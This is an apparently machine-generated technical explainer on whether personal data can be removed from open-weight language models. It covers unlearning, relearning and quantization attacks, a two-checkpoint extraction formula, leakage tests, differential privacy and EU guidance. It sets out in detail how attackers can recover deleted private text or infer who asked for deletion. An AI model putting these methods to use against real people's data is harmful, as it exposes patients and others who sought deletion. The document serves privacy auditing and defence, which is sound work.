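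$Y$ is the fact, $\theta$ is the trained weights, $U$ is the unlearning procedure, and $I$ is mutual information, which measures how much one thing reveals about another. Suppose Alice's number ends in 7. If it had ended in 4, training would have produced slightly different weights. After complete removal, nobody could tell from the weights which of the two digits was in the training data. The definition covers only facts that are practically impossible to guess, because a model can still infer some email addresses from a name.

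A model that has merely learned to avoid the right digit doesn't meet this definition. If the right digit is 7 and it becomes far less likely than the other nine, anyone who can read the logits can identify it.

No new release can make the last claim true, because earlier copies of the weights still hold the number. Versions that other people have fine-tuned and published under their own names may hold it too.

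### How a model unlearns and relearns

A typical approximate method reverses ordinary training on the text the model should forget, while continuing ordinary training on other text. The software adjusts the weights to lower

$$L(\theta) = -\ell(\theta; F) + \lambda\,\ell(\theta; R)$$

Here $\ell(\theta; F)$ is the model's average loss on the text it should forget, $\ell(\theta; R)$ is its average loss on a sample of text it should keep, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. Because of the minus sign, lowering $L$ raises the loss on the unwanted text, which is why the method is called gradient ascent. If the model gives a digit of Alice's number a probability of 90%, the loss on that digit is about 0.1. If the probability falls to 1%, the loss rises to 4.6.

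Gradient ascent on its own can ruin a model because the loss can rise without limit. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested it on a model trained on BBC news articles. The model's score on questions about the articles it was meant to keep fell from 55 out of 100 to zero without the second term, and to 34 with it.

Their results also show that unlearning can go too far. One of their measures uses membership inference to compare the deleted articles with articles the model never saw, and a score of 0 matches a model retrained without the deleted articles. The original model scored −99.8, and the model that kept a score of 34 on the questions scored +87.1. The deleted articles could still be distinguished from unseen ones, presumably because the model now assigned them unusually low probability.

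A relearning attack reverses unlearning with a short run of ordinary fine-tuning. It often works because unlearning leaves the weights close to where they started. To protect the rest of the model, the three benchmarks that Zhang and colleagues surveyed use learning rates of 0.00001 or less, at most a thirtieth of the peak rate in Llama 3 8B's original training.

An attacker who fine-tunes a model on the deleted text must already have a copy, and the model may simply be learning that text again. Deeb and Roger therefore tested a model on facts they had left out of the fine-tuning. They made Llama 3 8B unlearn a set of unrelated facts, such as the years of twentieth-century events, then fine-tuned it on four fifths of them (628 facts) and tested it on the other 157. Learning the year of one event again doesn't reveal the year of another, so any improvement on the 157 must come from information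 still in the weights.

For facts from pretraining, fine-tuning the unlearned model recovered at least 88% of the accuracy that the original model reached after the same fine-tuning. The questions were multiple-choice, and guessing alone gets some of them right, so the share of knowledge recovered was somewhat lower, but most of the knowledge was still there.

The result was different for the birthdays of invented people, which the researchers had added by fine-tuning. After two of the three unlearning methods, the attack recovered less than 35% of the original accuracy, close to what a model that had never seen the birthdays could reach. Private data from a small fine-tuning set may therefore be easier to remove than data from pretraining, but this result comes from only one dataset.

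Deeb and Roger also checked that their test can find hidden facts. They stored birthdays in the first half of a model's layers, then unlearned them by changing only the second half. Accuracy fell from 98% to 35%, although the birthdays were still in the weights, and the attack raised it to 83%. A failed attack is weaker evidence than a successful one, because each fact might be hidden in a different way.

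In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, Xu, Yue and colleagues (2026) tested how much data a relearning attack needs. They used gradient ascent without the protective term to make Yi-6B, an open-weight model, unlearn research abstracts and computer code in 100 successive requests. Its accuracy on this text fell from 78.9% to zero. They then fine-tuned it on varying amounts of the deleted text, text it was meant to keep, or unrelated text. The table shows its accuracy on the deleted text after this fine-tuning.

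| Amount of fine-tuning data, relative to the deleted text | Deleted text | Text to keep | Unrelated text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 67.3% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| 30% | 75.8% | 11.2% | 6.5% |
| 60% | 77.1% | 45.2% | 38.8% |
| 100% | 79.2% | 75.9% | 65.7% |

An attacker with a tenth of the deleted text could restore most of the accuracy, and an attacker with none of the text could restore much of the accuracy by using more data. Part of this recovery is probably the return of general ability. In a similar run with a slightly lower learning rate, unlearning also left the model unable to solve any of a set of school maths problems, and relearning restored that skill too. A model that can write code again will do fairly well on any code file, even one it hasn't memorized.

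A comparison with a model that never saw the data helps separate the two effects. *Source-Free Class Relearning* (Dehghani, Piantanida and Shateri, 2026) makes this comparison for image classifiers that had unlearned one class of object. The attack uses only the released model and no images. It generates random points in the space of the model's internal values, relabels those near the boundaries between classes as the forgotten class, and retrains the last layer on them. After several unlearning methods, the attack made the classifier recognize the forgotten class again. For some of these methods, the recovery was greater than in a model retrained without the class, which suggests that unlearning had left traces. The attack doesn't reconstruct any training image.

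### Why quantization sometimes restores the text

Xu and colleagues also tried to recover the deleted text from Yi-6B without fine-tuning it. The results differed sharply:

| Attack | Accuracy on the deleted text |
|---|---|
| None | 0.00% |
| Quantizing the weights to 4 bits | 0.00% |
| Showing the model five examples of the deleted text | 0.01% |
| Rewording the prompt | 0.03% |
| Adding a standard jailbreak, a text meant to bypass refusals | 0.03% |
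| Relearning on the deleted text | 78.21% |

The failure of quantization seems to contradict Zhang and colleagues, who found that quantization can bring forgotten text back. Across the methods they tested that include a protective term, the unlearned models kept 21% of the knowledge they were meant to lose, and 83% after their weights were rounded to 4 bits. In one case, they made a model unlearn the Harry Potter novels and then gave it the openings of passages from them. Unlearning had reduced the similarity between its continuations and the real text from 99.8 to 13.0 out of 100, about the level of a model retrained without the novels (14.3). Rounding the weights to 4 bits raised the similarity to 75.6.

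Quantization replaces each weight with the nearest value on a coarse scale:

$$Q(w) = \Delta \cdot \text{round}\left(\frac{w}{\Delta}\right), \qquad \Delta = \frac{\max|w|}{2^{N-1}}$$

Here $w$ is a weight, $N$ is the number of bits, and $\Delta$ is the gap between neighbouring values. If the largest weight in a group is 200, the gap is 25 at 4 bits, so every weight between −12.5 and 12.5 becomes zero. Suppose unlearning moved a weight from 3 to 5. At 4 bits, both values round to zero. The 4-bit version of the unlearned model is therefore nearly the same as that of the original. At 8 bits, the gap is about 1.6, so the two values stay distinct, which explains why rounding to 8 bits brought back almost nothing.

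The two studies probably differ because unlearning moved the weights further in one than in the other. The 21% and 83% are averages for methods that protect the rest of the model by changing the weights very little, and rounding erases such small changes. The Yi-6B experiment used a hundred rounds of gradient ascent with no protective term, which changed the model's internal values too much for rounding to undo the damage. Quantization also recovered nothing when Zhang and colleagues used gradient ascent alone, and their model scored zero both before and after it. Prompting failed on Yi-6B because the model could no longer do much of anything.

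Nobody would want to use such a damaged model. Quantization can reverse the unlearning in the models that a developer might publish, even without an attacker. Many people run 4-bit versions of open-weight models because the full versions don't fit on their computers. Someone who makes or downloads one may restore the deleted text without knowing it.

Zhang and colleagues propose making larger updates to only the parts of the model most involved in the unwanted text. In the 4-bit version of the Harry Potter model, this lowered the similarity score from 75.6 to 16.4, but it also lowered the score from 51 to 36 on related material the model was meant to keep. When combined with another unlearning method, the approach reduced the model's score on general factual questions to zero. They describe the approach as highly sensitive to its settings.

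### Methods that resist relearning

Recent methods hold up much better against relearning. Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, trace the weakness of earlier ones to the directions in which they change a model's internal values. At each layer, Llama 3.1 8B represents a token as a list of 4,096 numbers. Across many texts, these lists vary a great deal along a few directions, which reflect features that the texts share, and very little along the rest. Standard unlearning mostly changes the few dominant directions, and relearning often reverses more than 90% of that change. In a simplified model of training, the share of the change that relearning reverses along direction $k$ is roughly

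$$1 - e^{-c\,\sigma_k^2\,T}$$

where $\sigma_k^2$ is the variance along that direction, $T$ is the number of relearning steps, and $c$ is a constant. If an attack reverses 95% of the change along one direction, it reverses only about 3% along a direction with a hundredth of the variance.

Their method, Minor Component Unlearning (MCU), removes the dominant directions from the internal values before calculating the unlearning loss, which shifts the change to the other directions. It works best when added to two existing techniques. MLP Breaking pushes the outputs of certain layers away from their original values, and CIR (Collapse of Irrelevant Representations) filters common directions out of the weight updates. Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), which can be added instead of MCU, searches for weights at which small changes won't undo the unlearning.

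The researchers used Deeb and Roger's attack to test these methods on multiple-choice questions about hacking, biology and the dates of events. In the table, the number before the arrow is the model's accuracy after unlearning, and the number after it is the accuracy after the attack. Guessing gives an accuracy of about 25%.

| Method | Hacking | Biology | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 57.6% | 64.0% | 68.4% |
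| Gradient ascent | 25.1% → 57.0% | 29.0% → 69.0% | 46.1% → 64.0% |
| MLP Breaking + CIR | 20.2% → 37.2% | 22.1% → 29.7% | 32.7% → 39.4% |
| MLP Breaking + CIR + SAM | 26.2% → 28.5% | 25.9% → 31.4% | 26.6% → 36.9% |
| MLP Breaking + CIR + MCU | 25.9% → 31.6% | 22.8% → 26.4% | 25.9% → 30.9% |

The attack brought back nearly everything after gradient ascent but very little after the best methods. MCU did best on biology and dates, and SAM did best on hacking. The held-out fifth contained only about 40 questions on hacking and 30 on biology, so gaps of two or three points between the best methods mean little, but the improvement over gradient ascent is far too large to be chance. The model also lost little general ability. With MCU, its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 65.1% to between 63.8% and 64.7%.

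Xiao and colleagues tried an attack designed to defeat their own method. The attacker has the original model and fine-tunes the unlearned one to reproduce the original's internal values on four fifths of the facts. Accuracy on the held-out hacking questions rose only from 25.8% to 28.7% with MCU, but from 25.2% to 58.6% after gradient ascent. An attacker who has the original model could simply ask it the questions, so robust unlearning is most useful before the first release, when no earlier copy is public.

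These results support a claim that the model resists relearning by someone who has most of the deleted facts. They don't establish that the remaining facts are gone from the weights. Xiao and colleagues did not test jailbreaks or quantization, and short facts in multiple-choice form differ from a phone number or a clinical note that the model has memorized word for word.

Xu and colleagues also report a case of seemingly irreversible forgetting, using a method that updates only the most influential weights. Accuracy on the deleted text fell from 78.9% to 27.8% and recovered only to 31.5% after fine-tuning on unrelated data. But accuracy on text the model was meant to keep also fell, from 65.5% to 51.4%. The attack was also weak, since the fine-tuning data included none of the deleted text. In their main experiments, fine-tuning on a tenth of that text was enough to restore performance.

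### Two checkpoints, before and after

Exact unlearning avoids these problems because the new model never trained on the deleted data. However, exact unlearning can still leak that data if the old model is public too. Wu, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Gold Standard*, studied a developer who fine-tunes a public model, publishes the result, receives deletion requests, and repeats the fine-tuning without the deleted records. A record that was also in the pretraining data would stay in the weights, since the developer repeats only the fine-tuning. The attacker has both versions and knows how each record begins.

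Training on the deleted records is what separates the old model from the new one. The researchers therefore treat the old model's predictions as a blend of the new model's predictions and the distribution $q$ of the deleted text:

$$p_{\text{old}} \propto p_{\text{new}}^{\,1-\lambda}\; q^{\,\lambda}$$

Here $p_{\text{old}}$ and $p_{\text{new}}$ are the probabilities that the two models give to the next token, and $\lambda$ is a number between 0 and 1 that grows with the amount of training on the deleted records. Solving for $q$, apart from a constant, gives the formula for the attack:

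$$\log q = \log p_{\text{new}} + w\,(\log p_{\text{old}} - \log p_{\text{new}}), \qquad w = \frac{1}{\lambda}$$

If $w$ is 1, this is the old model. A higher value boosts words that the old model gives a higher probability than the new one does. Suppose that after the words "The patient has", the old model gives "asthma" a probability of 45% and "psoriasis" 30%, while the new model gives them 45% and 5%. The old model on its own would answer "asthma". With $w$ at 2, each word's score is the square of its old probability divided by its new one, which comes to 0.45 for "asthma" and 1.8 for "psoriasis". The attack picks "psoriasis", the word that became less likely when the developer deleted the record.

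A token can also get a high score if both models give it a near-zero probability. The attack therefore ignores any token whose probability under the old model is less than a hundred-thousandth of the most likely token's.

Wu and colleagues tried this on BBC news articles (from the MUSE benchmark), biographies of fictitious authors (TOFU) and biology papers (WMDP), each time deleting a tenth of the data. They used two small open-weight models, Phi-1.5 and Llama 2 7B. The table shows how often the attacker recovered the rest of a deleted passage in full.

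| Data and model | New model alone | Old model alone | Both models |
|---|---|---|---|
| News, Phi-1.5 | 0.4% | 10.1% | 22.4% |
| News, Llama 2 | 1.3% | 38.4% | 43.8% |
| Biographies, Phi-1.5 | 0.5% | 7.0% | 12.0% |
| Biographies, Llama 2 | 1.0% | 9.3% | 13.3% |
| Biology, Phi-1.5 | 0.9% | 6.9% | 19.2% |
| Biology, Llama 2 | 0.6% | 5.0% | 7.5% |

An attacker could recover almost nothing from the new model alone, so exact unlearning worked for that model's weights. But an attacker with both models recovered more than from the old model alone, in two cases more than twice as much. This advantage was smaller when the old model had been trained for longer, because an attacker can extract a thoroughly memorized passage from the old model alone.

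The researchers repeated the experiment with 1,000 invented medical records. An attacker who might know a patient's name, date of birth and date of visit recovered 14% of the deleted records from the old model alone and 21% using both the old and corrected models. Publishing the corrected model therefore protects these patients from people who have only that model, but exposes them further to anyone who kept the old one.

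A pair of checkpoints should also help an attacker find out whose data the developer deleted, because the corrected model can serve as the reference model that outsiders can seldom afford to train. Suppose the addiction clinic in the earlier example removes a few former patients' intake forms at their request and releases a corrected model. The employer could then compare the loss on each staff member's line under both versions. If one person's line has become much harder to predict while the others have hardly changed, that person probably asked for deletion. Wu and colleagues tested extraction rather than this attack, and the signal from such a short line might again be too weak. Still, the risk matters because people who ask for deletion often have the most to hide.

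An attacker with only API access can make the same comparison if they saved the old model's logits before the deletion. But they will have logits only for the passages they thought to test then, while someone with the old weights can keep testing new names indefinitely.

Wu and colleagues tried two defences. One was to add unrelated text when repeating the fine-tuning, so that the difference between the models would reflect more than the deletion. Even with ten times as much added text as deleted text, which more than doubled the computation required, extraction fell only slightly and remained well above what an attacker could extract from the old model alone. The other was to add random noise to each weight update, an idea from differential privacy. With enough noise, the attacker gained little from having the second model, but the new model was then barely better on the data it was meant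 to keep than before any fine-tuning.

Even if a defence of this kind worked perfectly, anyone who kept a copy of the old model could still attack it directly. A developer could instead save up deletions for its next major model, with a different size, vocabulary and training set. Those differences would change the model far more than the added text did in these experiments, and might make the old and new models too different to compare usefully. But until the new model was released, people would keep downloading the version that holds Alice's number.

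## Which leakage tests remain meaningful

A developer can run most of the attacks described so far on its own model to find out what the model leaks before someone else does. If the weights will be public, such a test is informative only when the tester can do everything a downloader can. A downloader can read every logit, choose the exact input tokens, run the model as often as they like, fine-tune or quantize the weights, and compare them with any other public checkpoint.

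Some tests of open-weight models fall well short of what someone with the weights could find. AVID (2026), a public database of AI flaws, records a test in which the scanning program Garak gave Google's Gemma 3n excerpts from works of literature with gaps to fill. Garak sent the prompts to a copy hosted by Together AI and checked the answers. The model passed 225 of 256 attempts, meaning it did not give the missing word. In some of those passes, the right word may have been the model's second choice, which anyone with the weights could have seen.

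### What a pass and a fail show

In the table, a model passes a test if the tester finds no leak. The exception is the last row, where a pass means the developer has a formal guarantee, which is a proof about the training method.

| Test | API model: pass | API model: fail | Public weights: pass | Public weights: fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals and filters | The controls stopped these prompts | Users can get the data now | Almost nothing, since a downloader can remove the controls | The data leaks even with the controls on |
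| Sampled regurgitation | Leaks are rare with these prompts | Ordinary use can leak training text | Leaks are rare with these prompts, but a downloader can try others indefinitely | Anyone can repeat the leak |
| Extraction probability | The odds are low for the passages and openings tested | Repeated queries would produce the passage unless a control stops them | The odds are low for this version of the weights | Anyone can extract the passage |
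| Membership inference | This attack found no usable signal | Users may detect members if the API returns enough information | This attack found no usable signal | Downloaders can test records they hold |
| Extraction after fine-tuning | Matters only if customers can fine-tune the model | Those customers can recover the text | This fine-tuning recovered nothing | The text is still in the weights |
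| Planted canaries | The attack missed strings of this kind, at this number of copies | Training memorizes such strings | Same as for an API model | Similar real records are probably at risk |
| Formal guarantee | A proven limit on every attack | No proven limit, which is not itself a leak | The same limit, even after fine-tuning or quantization | No proven limit, which is not itself a leak |

A developer can calculate extraction probabilities for its own API model, because it has the weights. Outsiders can only sample. If $p_z$ is the chance that one try produces an exact copy, *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) gives the number of tries needed for a probability $p$ of seeing at least one copy:

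$$n \ge \frac{\log(1-p)}{\log(1-p_z)}$$

To have a 95% chance of seeing passage $z$ copied at least once, a tester needs about $3/p_z$ tries, where $p_z$ is the chance of a copy on each try. A tester who sees no copy in 1,000 tries can therefore rule out only chances above about 3 in 1,000. Ruling out a chance of one in ten million would take about 30 million tries for each passage.

An average over many passages can also hide the ones most likely to leak. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) tested an open-weight model called Comma on 1,000 passages from its training data, with ten tries each. Comma produced the correct next 50 tokens in 2.15% of the tries. The rate was 0.9% for passages that occurred only once in the data and 48.5% for those that occurred ten or more times. The latter group had only 26 passages but accounted for more than half of the successful extractions.

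Testers often leave out fine-tuning, even though any downloader can do it. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) fine-tuned GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek models only on Haruki Murakami's works, then tested them on 51 books by 32 other authors. For one of these books, the longest unbroken passage that Gemini or DeepSeek copied grew from 16 words at baseline to about 400 after fine-tuning. The gain varied widely between books, and for Zadie Smith's *On Beauty* it was only from 16 words to 19. The long passages can't have come from the fine-tuning data, which contained none of these books. A developer who tested only the original models would have missed them.

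### When a failed test proves a leak

A failed test is strong evidence only if the tester has ruled out other explanations for the output. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) illustrates this with a deliberately trivial attack, a prompt that asks OLMo 2 32B to repeat a given text word for word. The model did so for 70.1% of 3,000 passages from its training data and 70.6% of passages it had never seen, so the high rate is not evidence of memorization.

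The error is obvious in that prompt, but it is harder to spot when a prompt contains most of the missing phone number or email address. The Garak test has this weakness too. A model might fill a gap in a novel using a plot summary from a fan site, so some of the 31 failures may not show that the model memorized the passage.

Even with good controls, passing a leakage test is weaker evidence than failing one. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) describes extraction as an imperfect measuring tool that provides evidence of memorization when it succeeds but doesn't rule out memorization when it fails. If nothing is extracted, the tester has learned only that the attacks they tried didn't work on the passages they chose.

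Even when a model fails a membership inference test, the result needs careful wording. If members score higher on average than comparable non-members, the weights leak some information about membership, but an evaluator may still be unable to tell with confidence whether a particular person's record was in the training data.

### What developers publish

For the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025), Google ran the usual discoverable extraction test for memorization on a large sample of the training data. It counted exact matches and also counted a passage as approximately memorized if the edit distance was at most 10%. Gemma 3 memorized much less than earlier Gemma models by this measure. Approximate memorization was about 24 times as common as exact memorization, so a test for exact copies alone would have missed most of what Google found.

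Google also ran the memorized outputs through a program that detects personal data, and it found none for any Gemma 3 model. The program ignores context and produces many false alarms, so finding nothing is more convincing. But the strength of this evidence depends on the number of memorized outputs. If there were 1,000, finding no personal data would still be compatible with a true rate of 3 in 1,000.

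The search also covered only outputs that matched the training text, so it would have missed a patient's diagnosis that a model gave in different words.

Google's test used openings of only one length, but Llama 3.1 70B reproduced far more of *Beloved* when given a longer opening. The test also didn't cover membership inference or what someone might extract after fine-tuning the model. The result is good evidence that Gemma 3 rarely completes ordinary training passages. It is much weaker evidence about whether the model would reveal a particular person's details if they appear in the data many times.

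The public documents for Gemma 4, which Google placed on the EU market in April 2026, include a summary of the training data. AIAL, a research lab in Dublin that grades such summaries, gave it a C, mainly because Google provided general information where the template requires detail. In its model card for the version with 31 billion weights, the chipmaker NVIDIA states that Google filtered the data for sensitive material, and lists the properties of the testing dataset as "undisclosed". An outsider can't tell from a description of the filter how much personal data got past it, or how much of that data the model memorized.

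### Planted canaries

A developer can create a control group before training. Suppose the developer invents 1,000 contact entries, each with a random phone number, and tosses a coin for each one to decide whether to include it in the training data. Apart from chance, the two groups then differ only in whether the model was trained on them. If the finished model predicts the included numbers better than the excluded ones, training on them is the only plausible reason.

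These entries are canaries, like the random strings an author can hide in a web page, except that the developer controls all of them. Canaries harm nobody if they leak, and the developer can include some once and others 10 or 100 times to see how many copies it takes for an attack to succeed. The invented biographies in the *Hubble* models served much the same purpose.

The main drawback of a canary test is that it measures the risk to canaries, which may differ from the risk to real data. Models tend to memorize random digits more readily than ordinary text, so the test may overstate the risk to an ordinary sentence. It may also understate the risk to a real person whose number appears in the training data more often than any canary. The developer also has to add the canaries before training finishes.

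### A limit on every attack

Melis, Grange and colleagues (2025), in *PrivacyGuard*, which describes Meta's software for privacy tests, give the standard definition of differential privacy. A training method $M$ is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if, for all datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one record and every set $S$ of possible results,

$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D') \in S] + \delta$$

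Differential privacy requires randomness in training, since otherwise even a tiny change in the data could produce recognizably different weights. The smaller $\varepsilon$ is, the harder it is to tell from the weights which dataset the developer used. The parameter $\delta$ is a small allowance for cases in which the limit set by $\varepsilon$ fails.

This leads directly to a limit on membership inference. Let $D$ be the data with Alice's record and $D'$ the data without it, and let $S$ be all the models for which an attack would report that her record was in the training data. If it was, the chance of landing in $S$ is the attack's true positive rate (TPR). If it wasn't, the chance is the false positive rate (FPR). Therefore

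$$\text{TPR} \le e^{\varepsilon} \times \text{FPR} + \delta$$

With $\varepsilon = 2$ and a negligible $\delta$, $e^{\varepsilon}$ is about 7.39, so an attack with a false positive rate of 0.1% can have a true positive rate of at most about 0.74%. If 1,000 of a million candidates are members, such an attack would correctly flag at most about seven of them and wrongly flag about 999 other people.

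The limit is less comforting when the attacker already suspects someone. A positive result can multiply the odds of membership by up to 7.39, so an employer who thought there was a 50% chance that someone had attended the addiction clinic could raise that estimate to 88%.

The argument holds whether an attacker fine-tunes the model, quantizes it or invents a new method in ten years, because all of these attacks start from the same published weights. Differential privacy is therefore the only entry in the table that meets the criterion for public weights without anyone having to try each attack.

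Melis and colleagues also use the inequality in reverse. If an attack on canaries has a known true and false positive rate, then

$$\varepsilon \ge \ln\left(\frac{\text{TPR} - \delta}{\text{FPR}}\right)$$

The window-based attack on fine-tuned models, for instance, had a true positive rate of 14.6% at a false positive rate of 1%. A single model with those rates would have an $\varepsilon$ of at least about 2.7. Such an audit can disprove a privacy claim but can't prove one, because a better attack might give a higher figure. For a single image classifier, Melis and colleagues estimated an $\varepsilon$ of 2.37 with the full likelihood-ratio attack and only 1.11 with the version that needs less computation.

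Meta's team argues that such measurements are more practical than formal guarantees, which are often too cautious and make models less useful. This argument is reasonable when the developer can keep retesting a model and withdraw it if necessary. It is weaker for public weights, which can't be withdrawn, because the measurement covers only the attacks available at the time of testing.

### VaultGemma

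*VaultGemma* (2025) describes a model with 1 billion weights that Google trained with differential privacy from the start, the largest open-weight model of this kind at its release. At each step, training computes a separate gradient for every training sequence, shortens any gradient above a fixed length and adds random noise before updating the weights. The shortening limits how much one sequence can contribute, and the noise hides what remains. Google averaged over roughly 518,000 sequences per update to keep the noise from overwhelming the gradient.

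The guarantee of $\varepsilon \le 2$ and $\delta \le 1.1 \times 10^{-10}$ applies to each sequence of 1,024 tokens (roughly 780 words) rather than to each person. A sequence may contain several short documents or part of a long one.

Google tested VaultGemma the same way as Gemma 3, on about a million training samples, and detected no exact or approximate memorization. Every Gemma model it had trained without differential privacy showed some. The result is consistent with VaultGemma's differential privacy guarantee, but the test has the same gaps as the one for Gemma 3. A set of samples with more text that recurs across documents might give a different result.

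The protection made the model much less capable. VaultGemma scored 11.2% on TriviaQA, a set of general knowledge questions, while Gemma 3 1B scored 39.8%. On HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a passage, the scores were 39.1% and 61.0%. Some of the gap probably comes from Gemma 3's newer training recipe. Google says VaultGemma is about as useful as non-private models from five years earlier. GPT-2, a 2019 model with 1.5 billion weights, scored 6.0% on TriviaQA and 47.9% on HellaSwag.

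In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) looked at what the model writes when it doesn't know something. They gave several models the titles of Wikipedia articles, had them write the articles, and used another model to check each claim against the original. On science topics, 39.5% of VaultGemma's claims were correct, compared with 50.4% for Gemma 3 1B. GPT-2 scored 39.1%, although the articles didn't exist when it was trained. The automatic checker often disagreed with human judges, but in a separate test of fine-tuned models, the judges also found more errors with differential privacy.

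Privacy noise seems to spread probability over more tokens, including wrong ones. A limit on what a model can learn from one record also applies to both a private phone number and a scientific fact that appears on a single page. Ramesh and colleagues trained GPT-2 on invented facts, such as the capitals of fictional places. Without privacy noise, the model learned facts that appeared once in each of 15 passes through the data. With noise and $\varepsilon$ at 13 or below, it failed to learn even facts that appeared 60 times per pass, or 900 times in all.

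### People who appear more than once

VaultGemma's guarantee weakens quickly for someone whose details appear in several sequences. To see how much, suppose Alice appears in $k$ of them and remove these one at a time. Each removal allows another factor of $e^{\varepsilon}$, and the small allowances add up too:

$$\text{TPR} \le e^{k\varepsilon} \times \text{FPR} + \delta\,\frac{e^{k\varepsilon} - 1}{e^{\varepsilon} - 1}$$

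With VaultGemma's figures and a false positive rate of 0.1%, this gives the following limits.

| Sequences that mention Alice | Highest possible true positive rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.74% |
| 2 | 5.5% |
| 3 | 40% |
| 4 | No useful limit |

A single web page can end up in four sequences. Google also sampled some documents up to seven times, though for most sources it was fewer than three. The guarantee treats every copy as a separate record, so someone whose phone number is at the bottom of a hundred archived emails has practically no formal protection.

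These are worst cases, and actual leakage is probably far lower. GPT-2 couldn't learn a fact from 60 copies at an $\varepsilon$ of 13, so four copies of a phone number are unlikely to be enough at an $\varepsilon$ of 2. But the experiment used only five facts for each number of copies, and VaultGemma learned many facts that are common on the web. It would presumably learn a private detail in the same way if the detail were repeated often enough, and we can't tell from the guarantee how many repetitions that would take.

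A developer could protect all of a person's data together by treating everything about that person as a single record. A hospital can do this with its clinical notes, since each note belongs to a known patient. This is hardly possible with web text, because nobody has a list of which pages mention which person.

A differential privacy guarantee covers only the training run that used it. Google trained VaultGemma with differential privacy on the same data as Gemma 2, whose weights are public and have no such protection. VaultGemma adds little to the risk for anyone in that data, but an attacker can use Gemma 2 instead. Similarly, a hospital that fine-tunes an ordinary open-weight model with differential privacy protects its own notes, but not anything the base model had already memorized.

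### Attacks of rising difficulty

Few developers will accept VaultGemma's loss of quality, so most will have to rely on attack tests. France's data protection authority, the CNIL, sets out a procedure for these tests in *Analysing the status of an AI model with regard to the GDPR* (2026), which is meant to help developers decide whether privacy law applies to a model. The CNIL recommends starting with simple attacks and moving on to harder ones. Its list includes regurgitation tests, membership inference, reconstruction attacks and a measure of how much the model can store. The CNIL also warns that resistance to one technique doesn't imply resistance to another, and that the assessment must account for direct access to the model, which anyone can get when the weights are public.

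The CNIL gives the example of a hospital that trains a model to help write consultation reports. The hospital pretrains the model on public text and fine-tunes it on medical reports with the patients' names removed. Simple prompts then extract personal data from the public text, but nothing from the medical reports. The hospital can stop there and assume that the reports are as easy to extract as the public text, which saves effort but commits it to stricter safeguards. Or it can try stronger attacks to find out how exposed the reports are.

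Stopping early makes sense after a failed test because the hospital assumes the worst about everything it hasn't tested. If simple prompts had extracted nothing, the hospital would still have to run the harder attacks before treating the model as safe to publish. For public weights, those attacks should include fine-tuning and a comparison with the base model if that is public too.

Running all these attacks takes expertise that most hospitals don't have. CNIL's *PANAME* (2025) announced a joint project to build a common tool, noting that the research was scattered, that much of the code needed substantial work before companies could use it, and that no standard framework existed. The CNIL is working with the cybersecurity agency ANSSI, the digital regulation unit PEReN and a research project led by the institute Inria. They published the first version of the tool, an open-source library,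 on 7 December 2026, according to Lausson's *C'est quoi PANAME, ce nouvel outil français qui attaque les IA* (2026).

About thirty companies tried PANAME before its release. According to Data Governance Signal's *CNIL, Inria, PEReN and ANSSI release PANAME, an open-source library*, the library handles an audit from connecting to the model to producing the final report, and can run attacks with or without access to the model's internals. It supports GGUF, a file format many people use to run quantized models on their own computers. Auditors can therefore test the versions people actually use, which matters because quantization can bring back text that a developer tried to remove.

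A common library makes results easier to compare, but it can't supply everything a strong test needs. CNIL's call for volunteers, *Appel à manifestation d'intérêt (AMI)* (2026), asked applicants whether they could provide the reference models that some of the attacks require. Few organizations can do so for a large language model. PANAME's makers also caution that a test that finds no leaks doesn't rule them out.

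### Before and after release

The same test has different uses before and after release. If a developer finds a patient's diagnosis in a model it hasn't published, it can remove the record and retrain, or keep the model behind an API. The developer is also best placed to run the test then, because it knows what was in the training data, can hold back comparable records as controls, and can plant canaries before training. Outsiders who test the finished weights usually have none of these advantages unless the developer publishes the data.

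Testing can't stop a leak once the weights are public, but the CNIL still recommends that developers repeat their analysis regularly as attacks improve. If a test finds a leak, people who run the model can add a filter or switch to another model, and the developer can leave the record out of the next model's training data. Someone whose phone number is exposed can change it, though a patient can't change a diagnosis. The developer has to be careful when reporting the leak, because anyone could use a published prompt to extract the data.

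When a model fails a leakage test after its release, the result may concern many other models too. CNIL's *AI* (2026) describes Genmod, a tool for tracing which open-weight models derive from which others through fine-tuning or merging. If a base model has memorized Alice's number, Genmod can help identify published descendants that may have inherited it, so that someone can test them and warn their users. This kind of tracing doesn't cover private copies.

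## Whether weights are personal data

The CNIL designed its test procedure to determine whether the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to a model. Under the GDPR, storing, copying or sharing personal data counts as processing and needs a legal justification. If a model has memorized Alice's phone number and its weights count as personal data, every company that keeps a copy of the weights is processing her data. If the weights don't count as personal data, the GDPR still covers the text the developer trained on and any answer that names her, but not the weights themselves.

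### The European Data Protection Board's argument

The EDPB, which brings together Europe's national data protection authorities, took up the question in December 2024 at the request of the Irish authority. Its argument runs as follows:

1. Personal data is any information relating to a person whom someone can identify, taking into account all the means that the controller or anyone else is reasonably likely to use.
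2. Information from the training data may remain "absorbed" in the weights, in a mathematical form that looks nothing like the original text.
3. The form makes no difference if someone can get the information back out.
4. A model trained on personal data is therefore anonymous only if the chance of obtaining that data is insignificant for every person concerned, both directly from the weights and through queries.
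5. The assessment must consider direct access to the model. If the model is public, an unknown number of people can try an unknown range of methods on it.
6. Measures that change a model's outputs may make queries less revealing without reducing the risk of direct extraction.

The Board concludes that models trained on personal data aren't always anonymous, so authorities must decide case by case. A model fine-tuned to imitate a particular person's voice clearly can't be anonymous, because its purpose is to reproduce that person's data.

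The fourth step is the most demanding, because the chance must be insignificant for every person rather than on average. If a developer tries to extract data about 10,000 people chosen at random from a dataset covering 100 million and gets nothing, about 30,000 people in the dataset could still be exposed.

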